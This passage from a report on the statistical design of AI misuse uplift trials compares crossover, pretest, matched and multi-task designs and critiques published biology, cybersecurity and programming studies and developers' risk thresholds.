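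The choice of design depends on how the error from carryover compares with the error from chance. Only the error from chance shrinks as a study grows. The table shows the typical error of each estimate (the square root of the average squared error), in standard deviations of the score, for the earlier example, with ρ at 0.6 and λ at 0.25.

| Total participants | Crossover | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
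| 26 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

With fewer than about 200 people, a crossover gives a more accurate estimate on average than separate groups, despite its bias. With more people, separate groups are more accurate. If nearly all the money goes to sessions rather than recruitment, the same budget covers twice as many people in separate groups, which makes them more accurate whenever the budget would cover a crossover of more than about 77 people.

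Analysing both periods of a crossover also gives more power than using the first alone across a surprisingly wide range of carryover. Willan, in *Using the maximum test statistic in the two-period crossover clinical trial*, reports that this holds if carryover, as a proportion of the treatment effect, is less than 2 − √(2(1 − ρ)). For ρ at 0.6 the limit is 1.11, so the crossover is more likely to detect uplift even if people keep the entire benefit after they stop using AI, although its estimate would then be half the true size. A crossover can therefore be a good way to establish that a model helps, even when it gives a poor estimate of how much.

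These calculations treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but for a safety evaluator an underestimate is usually worse. If the aim is to rule out uplift above some threshold, separate groups are the better choice unless researchers can make a strong case that little of what people learn will carry over. Separate groups are also better when the evaluator wants to know what complete novices can do, or when the task is a long project in which learning is much of the benefit. Greenwald likewise argues that researchers who want the effect of a treatment on unpractised people must use separate groups, and that concerns about one condition influencing another should outweigh statistical efficiency.

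Always preferring separate groups is not safe either. *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, a paper on experiments in economics, argues against this and recommends weighing the two designs case by case. A between-subjects study with 13 people per arm can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so it may miss a serious effect that a somewhat biased crossover would detect.

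A crossover makes most sense when suitable participants are scarce and differ greatly in ability, and when the tasks are short and doing one teaches little about the others. Experienced specialists suit this design because there are few of them and they already know most of what a chatbot would teach them about their own field. Recruiting fewer people also limits how many learn sensitive material, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for keeping its biology trial small. Everyone in a crossover uses the AI, but a crossover of 26 people still gives it to fewer people than an equally powerful study with separate groups, which would need 63 in its AI arm.

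Crossovers are also well suited to comparing two AI systems, such as a new model with its predecessor or the same model with and without safeguards. Participants learn something from the AI in either order, so κ and λ are likely to be similar and much of the carryover will cancel. For example, if people carry over 0.25 from the new model and 0.20 from the old one, the estimated difference will be only 0.025 too low.

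## Studies in which the same people worked with and without AI

The February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, used both within-subjects and between-subjects comparisons. In the within-subjects part, ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology alternated between working with and without AI as they answered questions from six written biology tests. The 47 people in the between-subjects part worked on long computing tasks.

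AI users did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The table gives four of the average scores.

| Task | Comparison | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Same people | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions on handling human pathogens | Same people | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of three programming tasks | Separate groups | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology exercise | Separate groups | 58.2% | 53.4% |

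The study's best-known result is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) for the accuracy of novices with LLMs compared with those without. The abstract presents this as a ratio of accuracies, but statistically adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times as high. If accuracy without AI was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times as high.

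The scoring probably made the ratio larger. On three of the written tests, a participant had to pick out every correct statement in a list, and a partly right answer counted as wrong. If each virology question had six statements and people judged each one independently, scores of 5.1% and 27.7% would mean that they judged 61% of statements correctly without AI and 81% with it. That is a 1.3-fold improvement per statement, which becomes 5.4-fold when all six have to be right. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many changes each answer would need to be fully correct, and AI users' answers needed fewer at every checkpoint.

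### Many answers from ten people

The ten people in the within-subjects part gave at least 394 answers, or about 40 each. These provide less evidence than answers from 394 different people would, because someone who reads carefully or writes good prompts will do so on every question. Some questions are also harder for everyone.

The usual solution is a mixed model, which splits each result into several parts:

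result = average for that test and condition + the person's ability + the person's own response to AI + the question's difficulty + noise.

Zhang and colleagues describe such a model for features of the written answers, such as length and stated confidence, and the accuracy figure probably comes from a similar model. The most important term for estimating uplift is the one that lets the effect of AI differ from person to person. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that everyone gains equally from AI, which makes the interval too narrow if they don't. The researchers treated this term as optional and dropped it when their software couldn't fit the full model.

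Asking each person more questions can't make up for having too few people. Suppose accuracy averages 10% without AI and 30% with it, and individuals' true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the standard error of the estimated gain when each person answers half the questions with AI.

| People | Answers per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 5.0 points |
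| 10 | 400 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 40 | 1.6 points |

With ten people, the standard error cannot fall below 3.2 points, however many questions they answer. For the same total number of answers, a hundred people answering four questions each would give a better estimate than ten people answering forty each.

A study of ten people can still show that AI helps people like them. If AI made no difference, the chance of all ten doing better with it would be about one in a thousand. But even if all ten did better, about a quarter of similar people could gain nothing. A study of ten people also can't show how much an unusually able user would gain, or whether people with some biology training gain less. In one of the paper's sample comments, a participant working without AI mentions relying on past laboratory work, which is surprising in a study of novices.

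The between-subjects part had more people but few per task, with 15 on each computing task. If each person either passed or failed the programming task in the first table, the averages match 7 successes among 9 people with AI and 1 among 6 without, which would give a two-sided p-value of 0.04. On another programming task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, but this is probably not a share of individuals. That percentage and the others in the same table fit a total of 77, while the whole study had only 57 people. The researchers may have counted some people more than once, for instance once per test.

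### Alternating instead of randomising

A shared spreadsheet gave each of the ten people a starting condition, and they switched conditions after every task. The order of conditions was not randomised. Participants picked their own tasks from the spreadsheet and were told to work on whichever test had the fewest completed tasks.

Strict alternation gives each person almost the same number of tasks under each condition and spreads practice evenly between them. But everyone knows which condition comes next, so a participant about to work without AI could choose a question that looked easy, which would shrink the measured uplift. This bias was probably small, because the researchers gave the tests code names and the rule about which test to work on gave participants little choice.

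Other factors might also alternate in step with access to the AI. For example, a person who did one task each morning and one each afternoon would always have the AI at the same time of day. Such patterns can still occur under randomisation, but only by chance, which the statistical test takes into account. With alternation, the p-value relies on the assumption that nothing else relevant followed the same pattern. The researchers could have randomised the order within blocks of four tasks, which would have kept the number of tasks with and without AI equal and made the next condition harder to predict.

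Carryover could have made the estimated uplift too low, but the sample comments suggest that there was little of it. One AI user wrote about finding answers more than learning the principles behind them. Carryover may be larger in other studies. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) studied 58 people doing defensive cybersecurity tasks, such as spotting fraudulent emails, and observed a learning effect when participants moved from working with an LLM to working alone. Some of that effect may have come from ordinary practice.

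Participants could have become discouraged when working without AI, which would have biased the estimate of uplift upwards. After each task without AI, Zhang and colleagues asked participants which obstacles an LLM might have helped them overcome, so the expected result was easy to guess. Participants could also stop if they had made no progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. But scores without AI hardly changed during a task, so working longer would probably not have helped much.

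### Novices with AI, models alone and experts

The researchers also gave the questions to the models without any human involvement. The models often did better alone.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Handling human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

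A novice who copied such a model's answers every time would have done about twice as well on molecular biology as the novices actually did. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, and people may have deferred most on easy questions, where the models were usually right.

Comparing novices with the best model is somewhat unfair to the novices, because researchers identify the best model only after marking the answers. When chatbots disagree, a novice has to guess which one to trust, as would someone with harmful intentions. Participants often expressed uncertainty about conflicting answers in their comments. The average model is therefore a fairer comparison, and it did no better than the novices on the pathogen questions.

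The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to interpret. The test had only 18 questions in this study, and a few participants found some of them posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The models had only one attempt at each question, while people had up to four hours.

Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% on virology troubleshooting, compared with 22.2% for the experts, but they had up to 90 minutes per question while the experts had 15 to 30. The result therefore does not show how the two groups would compare with equal time.

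Novices were overconfident both with and without AI, but less so with it. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% of the time without it.

### Meta's hacking challenges

An earlier study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), used a simpler within-subjects design. Meta tested Llama 3 405B with 62 employees, 31 of them specialists in offensive security and 31 with technical jobs but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine using a search engine but no LLM. They then spent an hour on a different machine, using both a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed, from surveying the target to taking full control of it.

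The novices completed 32 phases in the first hour and 39 in the second, an increase of 22% (p = 0.34). The specialists completed 6% fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75). No novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

Everyone worked without AI in the first hour and with it in the second. By the second hour, participants had practised on a similar problem, and some were running late for meetings. If practice alone had helped seven of the 31 novices get one phase further, it would account for the entire gain. If time pressure had instead reduced the novices' total by seven phases, the model's real benefit would have been 14 phases, or 44%. Either is consistent with the data, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that they can't tell whether AI, chance or bias produced the difference. Differences in difficulty between the machines are less of a problem, because the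 researchers randomly assigned half of each group to start with one machine and half with the other.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper announcing the models, describes the uplift as insignificant for both groups. The uplift was not statistically significant, but the study is weak evidence that the model gave no help.

The analysis also seems to have lost the main advantage of testing the same people twice. Wan and colleagues compared completion times with a log-rank test, which normally treats the two sets as coming from different people. A paired analysis would have removed much of the variation in skill, which the researchers blamed for the lack of a statistically significant result. Dropout may have mattered too, since 85 people signed up for a session and only 62 completed both hours.

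Putting the AI second does at least prevent carryover from the model to the work done without it. Meta could have kept this order and added a group that worked without the model in both hours. The change in that group's performance between the two hours would have shown the combined effect of practice, tiredness and time pressure.

In the within-subjects part of Amazon's 2026 trial, Gupta and colleagues had people revise their own plans with a model on a second day, but nobody revised a plan without one. Any improvement could therefore come from the model, the extra time, or both. Extra time usually improves a plan, so this comparison probably overstates the model's benefit. That makes the uplift in the radiological part a little less certain, although people who had the model from the start also did better there.

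### Randomising tasks instead of people

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers listed tasks they needed to do on their own projects. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI, which let them compare the same person's work with and without it. The trial did not study misuse, but misuse researchers could use the same method.

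Each programmer did about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. No task had to be done twice. Each task was randomly assigned to a condition separately, so programmers couldn't predict which condition would come next, unlike the ten people in the biology study.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Participants' impressions are therefore a poor substitute for measurement. In Meta's study, 71% of novices said the model had helped them learn faster, but participants' opinions of the model were almost uncorrelated with how much their speed improved.

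METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers (95% interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% shorter to 9% longer). But METR considers these figures unreliable because participants' reluctance to work without AI had distorted the sample.

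Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided problems that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Randomisation can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks people submit.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time and ten on which it saves 60%. The average saving is 35%. If the programmer withholds five of the tasks on which AI saves 60%, the average for the submitted tasks falls to 27%, so even a perfectly run trial would underestimate the saving across all twenty. Some programmers who strongly preferred AI also declined to take part in METR's study. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

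Other distortions arose after randomisation. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest of these tasks, the completed ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Many programmers also ran AI agents in the background while doing other work, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR concludes that the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

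Misuse researchers can avoid the worst of this by choosing the tasks themselves, a change METR is also considering. Participants then can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most, though they can still give up when they have to work without it. Researchers could also randomise people instead of tasks, but this would reduce statistical power. METR points out that it would also reduce the selection of tasks but make the selection of people worse, since a programmer who dislikes working without AI half the time will be even less willing to do so for a whole study. As more people come to depend on AI, it may become harder in any design to recruit a control group willing to work normally without it.

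### Why the laboratory result was different

People did much better on the biology questions with AI, while Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant difference. Both studies used leading models from 2025, so model generation is unlikely to explain the different results. Chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. The main odds ratios were 4.16 for the questions and 0.78 for the laboratory sequence, and if the true ratios were equal, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time.

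The designs don't explain much of the gap either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, carryover would have reduced the measured uplift, though low effort without AI could have increased it. But some of the separate groups in that study also showed large gains, so the within-subjects comparison can't be the main reason for the gap.

Differences between participants may explain a little more, because half of those in the laboratory trial came from biological fields rather than subjects such as English or film.

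The difference in tasks is a more convincing explanation. A test question is already written, so participants can paste it into a chatbot, and many did. In a laboratory, people first have to notice that something is wrong and then describe it well enough to get useful advice. Many AI users in the laboratory trial also made mistakes in choosing DNA fragments, which takes no manual skill, so the difference is not simply between computer work and physical work. The long virology exercise, which posed a connected series of problems, also showed no gain from AI, but flaws in how the researchers ran it make that result hard to rely on.

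Even if AI improved people's answers equally on a test and in the laboratory, the two outcome measures could produce different results. A mistake on a test affects only one question, but the main laboratory outcome required success at three tasks, each of which depended on several decisions. If AI raised the chance of getting each of five successive steps right from 35% to 45%, and errors were independent, 1.8% of people would finish with AI and 0.5% without. In a trial with about 76 people in each arm, that would mean one or two successes with AI and probably none without, and the difference would almost certainly not be statistically significant.

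## Designs that combine the two comparisons

A crossover is precise because it scores each person twice, once with the AI and once without. But some people use the AI first, and what they learn from it biases their scores without it. Researchers can avoid this bias and still collect extra scores if the control arm doesn't use the AI until the main comparison is over.

### A test before randomisation

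Everyone first does a task without AI, called the pretest. Researchers then randomly assign people to do a second task with or without AI, and use the pretest to correct for differences in ability between the arms. Statisticians call this analysis of covariance:

adjusted uplift = difference in final scores − *b* × difference in pretest scores,

where *b* is how much final scores rise, within an arm, for each extra point on the pretest. Suppose the AI arm finishes 0.6 standard deviations ahead, but was already 0.2 ahead on the pretest, and *b* is 0.6. The adjustment attributes 0.12 of the gap to the luck of the assignment and estimates the uplift at 0.48.

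If pretest and final scores have a correlation of ρ, the pretest explains ρ² of the variance in final scores. The required sample is proportional to the remaining variance, so it is multiplied by 1 − ρ². Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007) derived this factor in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* and checked it with simulations. It gave slightly too small a sample for very small trials, which adding one person per arm fixed. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between separate groups takes 126 people without a pretest, or about 81 with one if ρ is 0.6. Nothing can carry over from the AI into the control condition, because the controls never use it.

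Researchers can instead keep all 126 people and use covariate adjustment to gain power. *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment* (2023) shows that adjustment multiplies 80% power by roughly 1 + ρ²/2, which raises it to about 94% here.

A simpler method is to compare how much each person improved since the pretest. This multiplies the required sample size by 2 − 2ρ, so it takes 101 people when ρ is 0.6 and 176 when ρ is 0.3. At a ρ of 0.3, this method needs more people than ignoring the pretest would, while analysis of covariance needs only 115.

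A pretest reduces the number of people needed more than it reduces total working time. If the pretest takes as long as the main task, 81 people complete 162 sessions, and the design saves working time only if ρ is above 0.71. A short test is therefore attractive even if it predicts less well. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the odds of success at cell culture nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in reasoning test score. Under the usual logistic model, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 with underlying skill, so adjusting for the test would reduce the required sample by at most about 12%.

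Adjustment also helps with pass/fail outcomes, as simulations in *Covariate adjustment in randomized controlled trials with dichotomous outcomes increases statistical power* (2004) showed, but it often reduces the required sample size only slightly. *Managing the resource demands of a large sample size in clinical trials* gives reductions ranging from 3%, when adjusting for a single yes/no characteristic that doubles the odds of the outcome, to 46%, for one that multiplies them by 30.

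### How a pretest can mislead

Participants must take the pretest before using the study's AI. If the AI arm practises with the model first and this raises its pretest scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the adjustment will treat that gain as a chance difference between the arms and underestimate the uplift by 0.12 standard deviations.

A pretest can also teach participants the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of people who take the same coding test twice and improve because they are familiar with it, which makes it look as though AI helped them. In a randomised trial, a practice gain that is equal in both arms cancels out when the arms are compared. But practice can also change how much the AI helps, as it can in a crossover. If the AI adds 10 points for people new to the task but 4 points for people who have already tried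 it once, a study with a pretest will report 4. A pretest of related skills, such as understanding a scientific text, teaches participants less about the task but usually predicts their performance less well.

Borm and colleagues' formula assumes that the pretest predicts final scores equally well in both arms. AI could break this assumption by bringing weak and strong participants to a similar level. If the correlation is 0.6 among controls and zero in the AI arm, the study needs about 115 people instead of 81. The adjusted estimate would still be sound, but a study planned for 81 people would have too little power. Borm and colleagues also advise researchers to name in advance the variables they will adjust for, since choosing them after seeing the data can produce spurious results.

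### Stratifying and matching

Researchers can also use information about participants when assigning them to arms. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) describes a harmless example, a trial of PowerGPT, an AI tool for calculating sample sizes. The trial had 36 participants, 18 from each of two institutions, and the researchers assigned nine from each institution to each arm. If they had split all 36 at random, one arm would have had at least 12 of the 18 people from one institution about 9% of the time.

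The 2026 guidelines recommend blocked randomisation within such strata for studies of fewer than 500 people. In each block of four, for instance, two people go to each arm, which keeps the arms balanced in size as people enrol. Stratification can't correct for unequal treatment, such as the training that only the AI arm received in the PowerGPT trial.

Matching takes stratification further by pairing people with adjacent pretest scores and randomly giving one member of each pair the AI. When partners have the same pretest score, their final scores have a correlation of ρ² across pairs, so close matching reduces the required sample by about as much as adjustment does. It also works when the relationship between pretest and final scores isn't a straight line. But everyone must take the pretest before anyone can start, and a simple paired analysis also excludes the partner of anyone who drops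 out. If 16% of people leave independently of one another, 29% of pairs lose at least one member.

### Several tasks in one condition

Another way to get more information from each person is to give them several tasks, all with AI or all without. If a person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, averaging *k* tasks multiplies the variance by

[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] ÷ *k*.

With four tasks and a ρ of 0.3, this factor is 0.475, so the study needs about 30 people per arm instead of 63. Extra tasks average out luck on any one task but not differences in ability between people, so the factor never falls below ρ. A high correlation helps in a crossover or with a pretest, but here it makes extra tasks less useful because each one adds less new information.

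OpenAI's biology trial tested its five tasks separately. If the correlation between a participant's scores on any two tasks was 0.3, testing the average over all five would have cut the minimum detectable effect, before correction for multiple comparisons, from 0.70 standard deviations to 0.47 without any extra participants.

The controls still learn nothing from the AI, but participants in both arms learn from doing the tasks. The average therefore mixes first attempts with later ones, and a researcher interested in complete beginners should also report results for the first task separately. Task order has to vary between participants so that the first task isn't the same for everyone.

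### Too few tasks

Four tasks are also usually a small sample of the tasks the researchers could have chosen. A task that is hard for everyone lowers scores equally in both arms, so it doesn't change the difference between them. But if AI helps a lot on some tasks and not at all on others, the average uplift depends on which tasks the researchers picked.

Statisticians handle this with crossed random effects, which treat both people and tasks as samples from larger populations. "Crossed" means that every person does every task. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give power formulas for many such designs. When people work in one condition and everyone does the same tasks, their formula is equivalent to

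variance of estimated uplift = 4ρ/*p* + 4(1 − ρ)/(*pq*) + *s*²/*q*.

There are *p* people, half in each arm, and *q* tasks. Scores on each task have a standard deviation of 1, and *s* is the standard deviation of the true uplift across tasks. The first term comes from differences between people, and the second from luck on individual attempts. The third comes from the choice of tasks, and only adding more tasks can shrink it.

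With 60 people, four tasks and ρ at 0.3, the standard error is 0.18 if uplift is the same on every task and 0.23 if *s* is 0.3. In the second case, if the average uplift across all possible tasks is 0.5, a test that allows for the choice of tasks can't have more than about 61% power, even with unlimited participants, because there are only four tasks to generalise from.

Ignoring the third term leads to false positives about tasks in general. Suppose the average uplift across all possible tasks is zero and *s* is again 0.3. An analysis that ignores variation between tasks will report a significant difference, in either direction, about 13% of the time with 60 people and 49% with 600. The rate rises because the larger study measures uplift on those four tasks more precisely, and that uplift rarely equals the average across all tasks. Judd and colleagues suspect that many failed replications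 in psychology have this cause.

Choosing very similar tasks reduces *s* but narrows the range of tasks the result applies to. A better approach is to write more tasks and divide them among participants. Suppose the 60 people are split into ten groups of six, with three people from each arm, and each group gets its own four tasks. The study then covers 40 tasks in the same 240 sessions, and the standard error falls from 0.23 back to 0.18. The main drawback is having to write and check 36 more tasks, which is easier for test questions than for laboratory procedures.

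Researchers who care about only one particular task can leave out the third term, but they can't then conclude from their results whether AI helps with biology in general.

### Giving the control arm AI at the end

In a delayed-access design, one group has AI in both phases and the control group gets it only in the second. Researchers can compare the two groups in the first phase, then compare the control group's performance with and without AI.

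Suppose AI adds 10 points and practice adds 6. The controls, who get AI only in the second phase, improve by 16 points between phases. The AI arm, which has it in both, improves by 6, so subtracting gives the correct uplift of 10. This assumes that practice without AI prepares people for the second phase as well as practice with AI does. If working alone makes the controls better at questioning the AI, and this adds 3 points, they will improve by 19 and the estimate will be 13. They will also finish 3 points ahead of the AI arm. A clear gap between the arms in the second phase therefore suggests that the assumption is wrong, though a small study may miss a 3-point gap.

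If the assumption holds, researchers can treat the second phase like a pretest taken afterwards and adjust the first-phase comparison for it. At a ρ of 0.6, this again reduces the required sample from 126 to 81. But it is safer to recruit 126, make the first phase the main analysis, and use the second phase as additional evidence.

Promising controls later access to the model may reduce dropout among them and make it easier to recruit people who dislike working without AI. However, as in a crossover, controls may save their effort until they get it. Everyone also eventually uses the model, which matters if its safeguards are off.

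### More than pass or fail

Intermediate scores can reduce the required sample size as much as a change of design can. If only 6.7% of controls pass a task, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 183 people per arm. Adding one milestone that half the controls reach, and scoring people 0 for missing it, 1 for reaching it and 2 for passing the task, reduces this to about 81 per arm.

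This calculation assumes that skill follows a bell curve and that AI raises everyone's skill by the same amount. If AI helps people reach the milestone but no further, the average score will rise even though no more people finish the task. Researchers should therefore also publish completion rates, even when they are too imprecise to support a conclusion.

### Looking at the data early

Most of these sample sizes depend on a correlation, ρ, that researchers have to guess. They can check the guess partway through the study from everyone's combined data, as they can with the success rate in a pass/fail study. This is called blinded sample size recalculation. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025) studies the method for trials that adjust for baseline scores. A team that planned for 81 people assuming a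 ρ of 0.6, then found it was 0.3, could recruit 34 more. The check is rough, since an estimate of ρ from 40 people can easily be off by 0.2.

Looking at the difference between arms is riskier, because testing at the 5% level both halfway through and at the end gives an 8.3% chance of a false alarm. The O'Brien–Fleming rule keeps that chance at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and 0.048 at the end. Under this rule, a study planned for 126 people will stop halfway about 21% of the time if the true uplift is half a standard deviation, and about 88% of the time if it is a full standard deviation. When a study stops early, fewer people see sensitive material and the developer could add safeguards sooner.

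Studies that stop early because they have found uplift exaggerate the effect, since they stop only if the observed difference after 63 people is at least 0.7 standard deviations. Stopping early because no uplift has appeared is more dangerous, because the 95% interval at the halfway point extends about 0.5 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Even an observed difference of zero would barely exclude the uplift the study was designed to find. The stopping rules in the 2026 guidelines instead cover when to pause or halt a study because of poor data, for example if many more people drop out of one arm.

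This requires people to start at different times. In Active Site's trial, everyone worked over the same eight weeks, so by the time researchers knew how few would finish, it was too late to enlarge the group. A second group would probably have used newer models.

### The designs compared

The table compares the designs on the same task of detecting, with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, an average uplift of half a standard deviation of a single task's score. The comparison assumes equal arms, equal variance in both conditions, the same correlation ρ between any two of a person's scores, and the same uplift on every task. It also assumes that nobody drops out or breaks the rules and that no effects carry over from one session to the next. Each task or pretest counts as one session. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for ρ = 0.6 and the second for ρ = 0.3.

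| Design | People | Sessions | Main source of bias | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, one task | 126 | 126 | Contamination, discouraged controls | Long projects |
| Pretest with adjustment | 81 / 115 | 162 / 230 | Pretest teaches the task | Tasks with a good short pretest |
| Four tasks in one condition | 88 / 60 | 352 / 240 | Unrepresentative tasks | Short written or computer tasks |
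| Pretest and four tasks | 43 / 49 | 215 / 245 | Practice, unrepresentative tasks | Short tasks, scarce participants |
| AI for controls at the end | 126 | 252 | Practice mistaken for uplift in second phase | Tasks of moderate length |
| One early look | 128 at most, about 115 on average | Same as people | Exaggerated uplift after an early stop | Tasks people start at different times |
| Crossover | 26 / 44 | 52 / 88 | Learning from the AI | Short, unrelated tasks |

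The crossover needs the fewest people and sessions, but only because the table assumes no carryover. Among the designs that keep AI from the control group until the main comparison is over, a pretest combined with several tasks needs the fewest people, so a team that can find only 50 suitable specialists should consider it. Separate groups with one task need close to the least work. For an eight-week laboratory project, four tasks per person are impractical, and researchers can reasonably add little more than a short pretest.

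These numbers are useful for planning only if the assumptions are close to right. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers state clearly what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to show. For these designs, that means publishing both the ρ assumed in planning and the ρ observed in the study.

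## What uplift results can support in a safety decision

Even with a precise estimate of uplift, a developer deciding what to do about a model needs a threshold to compare the estimate with and some reason to think that the result would carry over from volunteers doing a safe task to attackers doing a dangerous one.

### What the thresholds ask for

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce or obtain potentially catastrophic weapons and deploy them. It crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise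 have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

A trial with novices is directly relevant to the threshold for non-novel weapons. Testing the threshold for novel weapons would require comparing teams that have the model with teams that have a leading specialist. Such a trial is hardly feasible, because detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 teams per arm, and the control arm alone would need 63 of the world's few hundred specialists.

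OpenAI's "High" level also depends on human uplift, since it concerns "meaningful" help to novices relative to the tools of 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is instead a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a control arm designed for one developer's threshold may not suit the other's.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what ratio or percentage-point gain would count as significant help, and OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful" in its definition either. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. That is a fair description of the science, but without a number set in advance, a developer can decide what counts as significant after seeing the result.

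Few developers have run trials to test these thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. It lists none for Google DeepMind, which also has a framework with risk thresholds, or for OpenAI, although OpenAI had earlier run its trial of GPT-4.

### Human trials in recent system cards

Anthropic has not fully replaced human trials with tests of the model alone. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card (the developer's published report of its safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology uplift trial in which people using that model made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control arm to 0.68 in a condition labelled "agentic Mythos Preview". The models differed less in the model-only tests.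 Scores on long virology tasks were already between 0.79 and 1.00, and on a test of virology troubleshooting the new model generally matched or slightly exceeded earlier ones.

Anthropic can assess a less capable model by comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such comparisons avoid a new trial for every release, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

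In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the non-novel threshold but not the novel one. It calls the latter conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thinks that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The novel threshold, about which Anthropic was least certain, is also the hardest to test with a human trial.

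### From a trial result to a risk

The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. An uplift trial provides evidence only about how AI changes the chance of success. Because researchers pay people to take part, they can't observe whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack.

The number of attempts may matter a great deal. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon.

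The success rate without AI also matters. Suppose a trial finds that AI raises success from 5% to 10%, and an evaluator wants to apply this to 20 real attempts per decade. Nobody knows the real success rate without AI, so the table uses two invented values. It shows the results both if AI doubles the real rate and if AI adds five percentage points to it.

| Real success rate without AI | Extra successes per decade if AI doubles the rate | Extra successes per decade if AI adds 5 points |
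|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 |

With the same risk ratio of 2, AI causes one extra attack every 500 years at the lower starting rate and one every five years at the higher rate. At the lower starting rate, applying the trial's risk difference instead of its risk ratio also changes the estimate fiftyfold, and the trial can't show which is right. If AI instead adds the same amount of skill to everyone and skill follows a bell curve, the rate of 0.1% would rise to about 0.3%, which is much closer to the 0.2% from doubling than to the result of adding the difference.

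Results from the proxy task also may not carry over to a real attack. Most biological evaluations test whether a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood. If AI is more useful for operations than for laboratory work, a laboratory trial will underestimate its effect.

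Current participants' results may also be a poor predictor of uplift for future users. METR notes in its post on the lessons of the Active Site trial that outside developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Uplift could therefore grow after a trial ends even if the model does not change.

### Average effects and the most capable few

Suppose scores follow a bell curve and only people who score at least three standard deviations above the no-AI average could carry out a dangerous project. The table shows how many people would reach that level under different assumptions about AI.

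| Effect of AI on scores | Average gain | People per 100,000 who reach the level |
|---|---|---|
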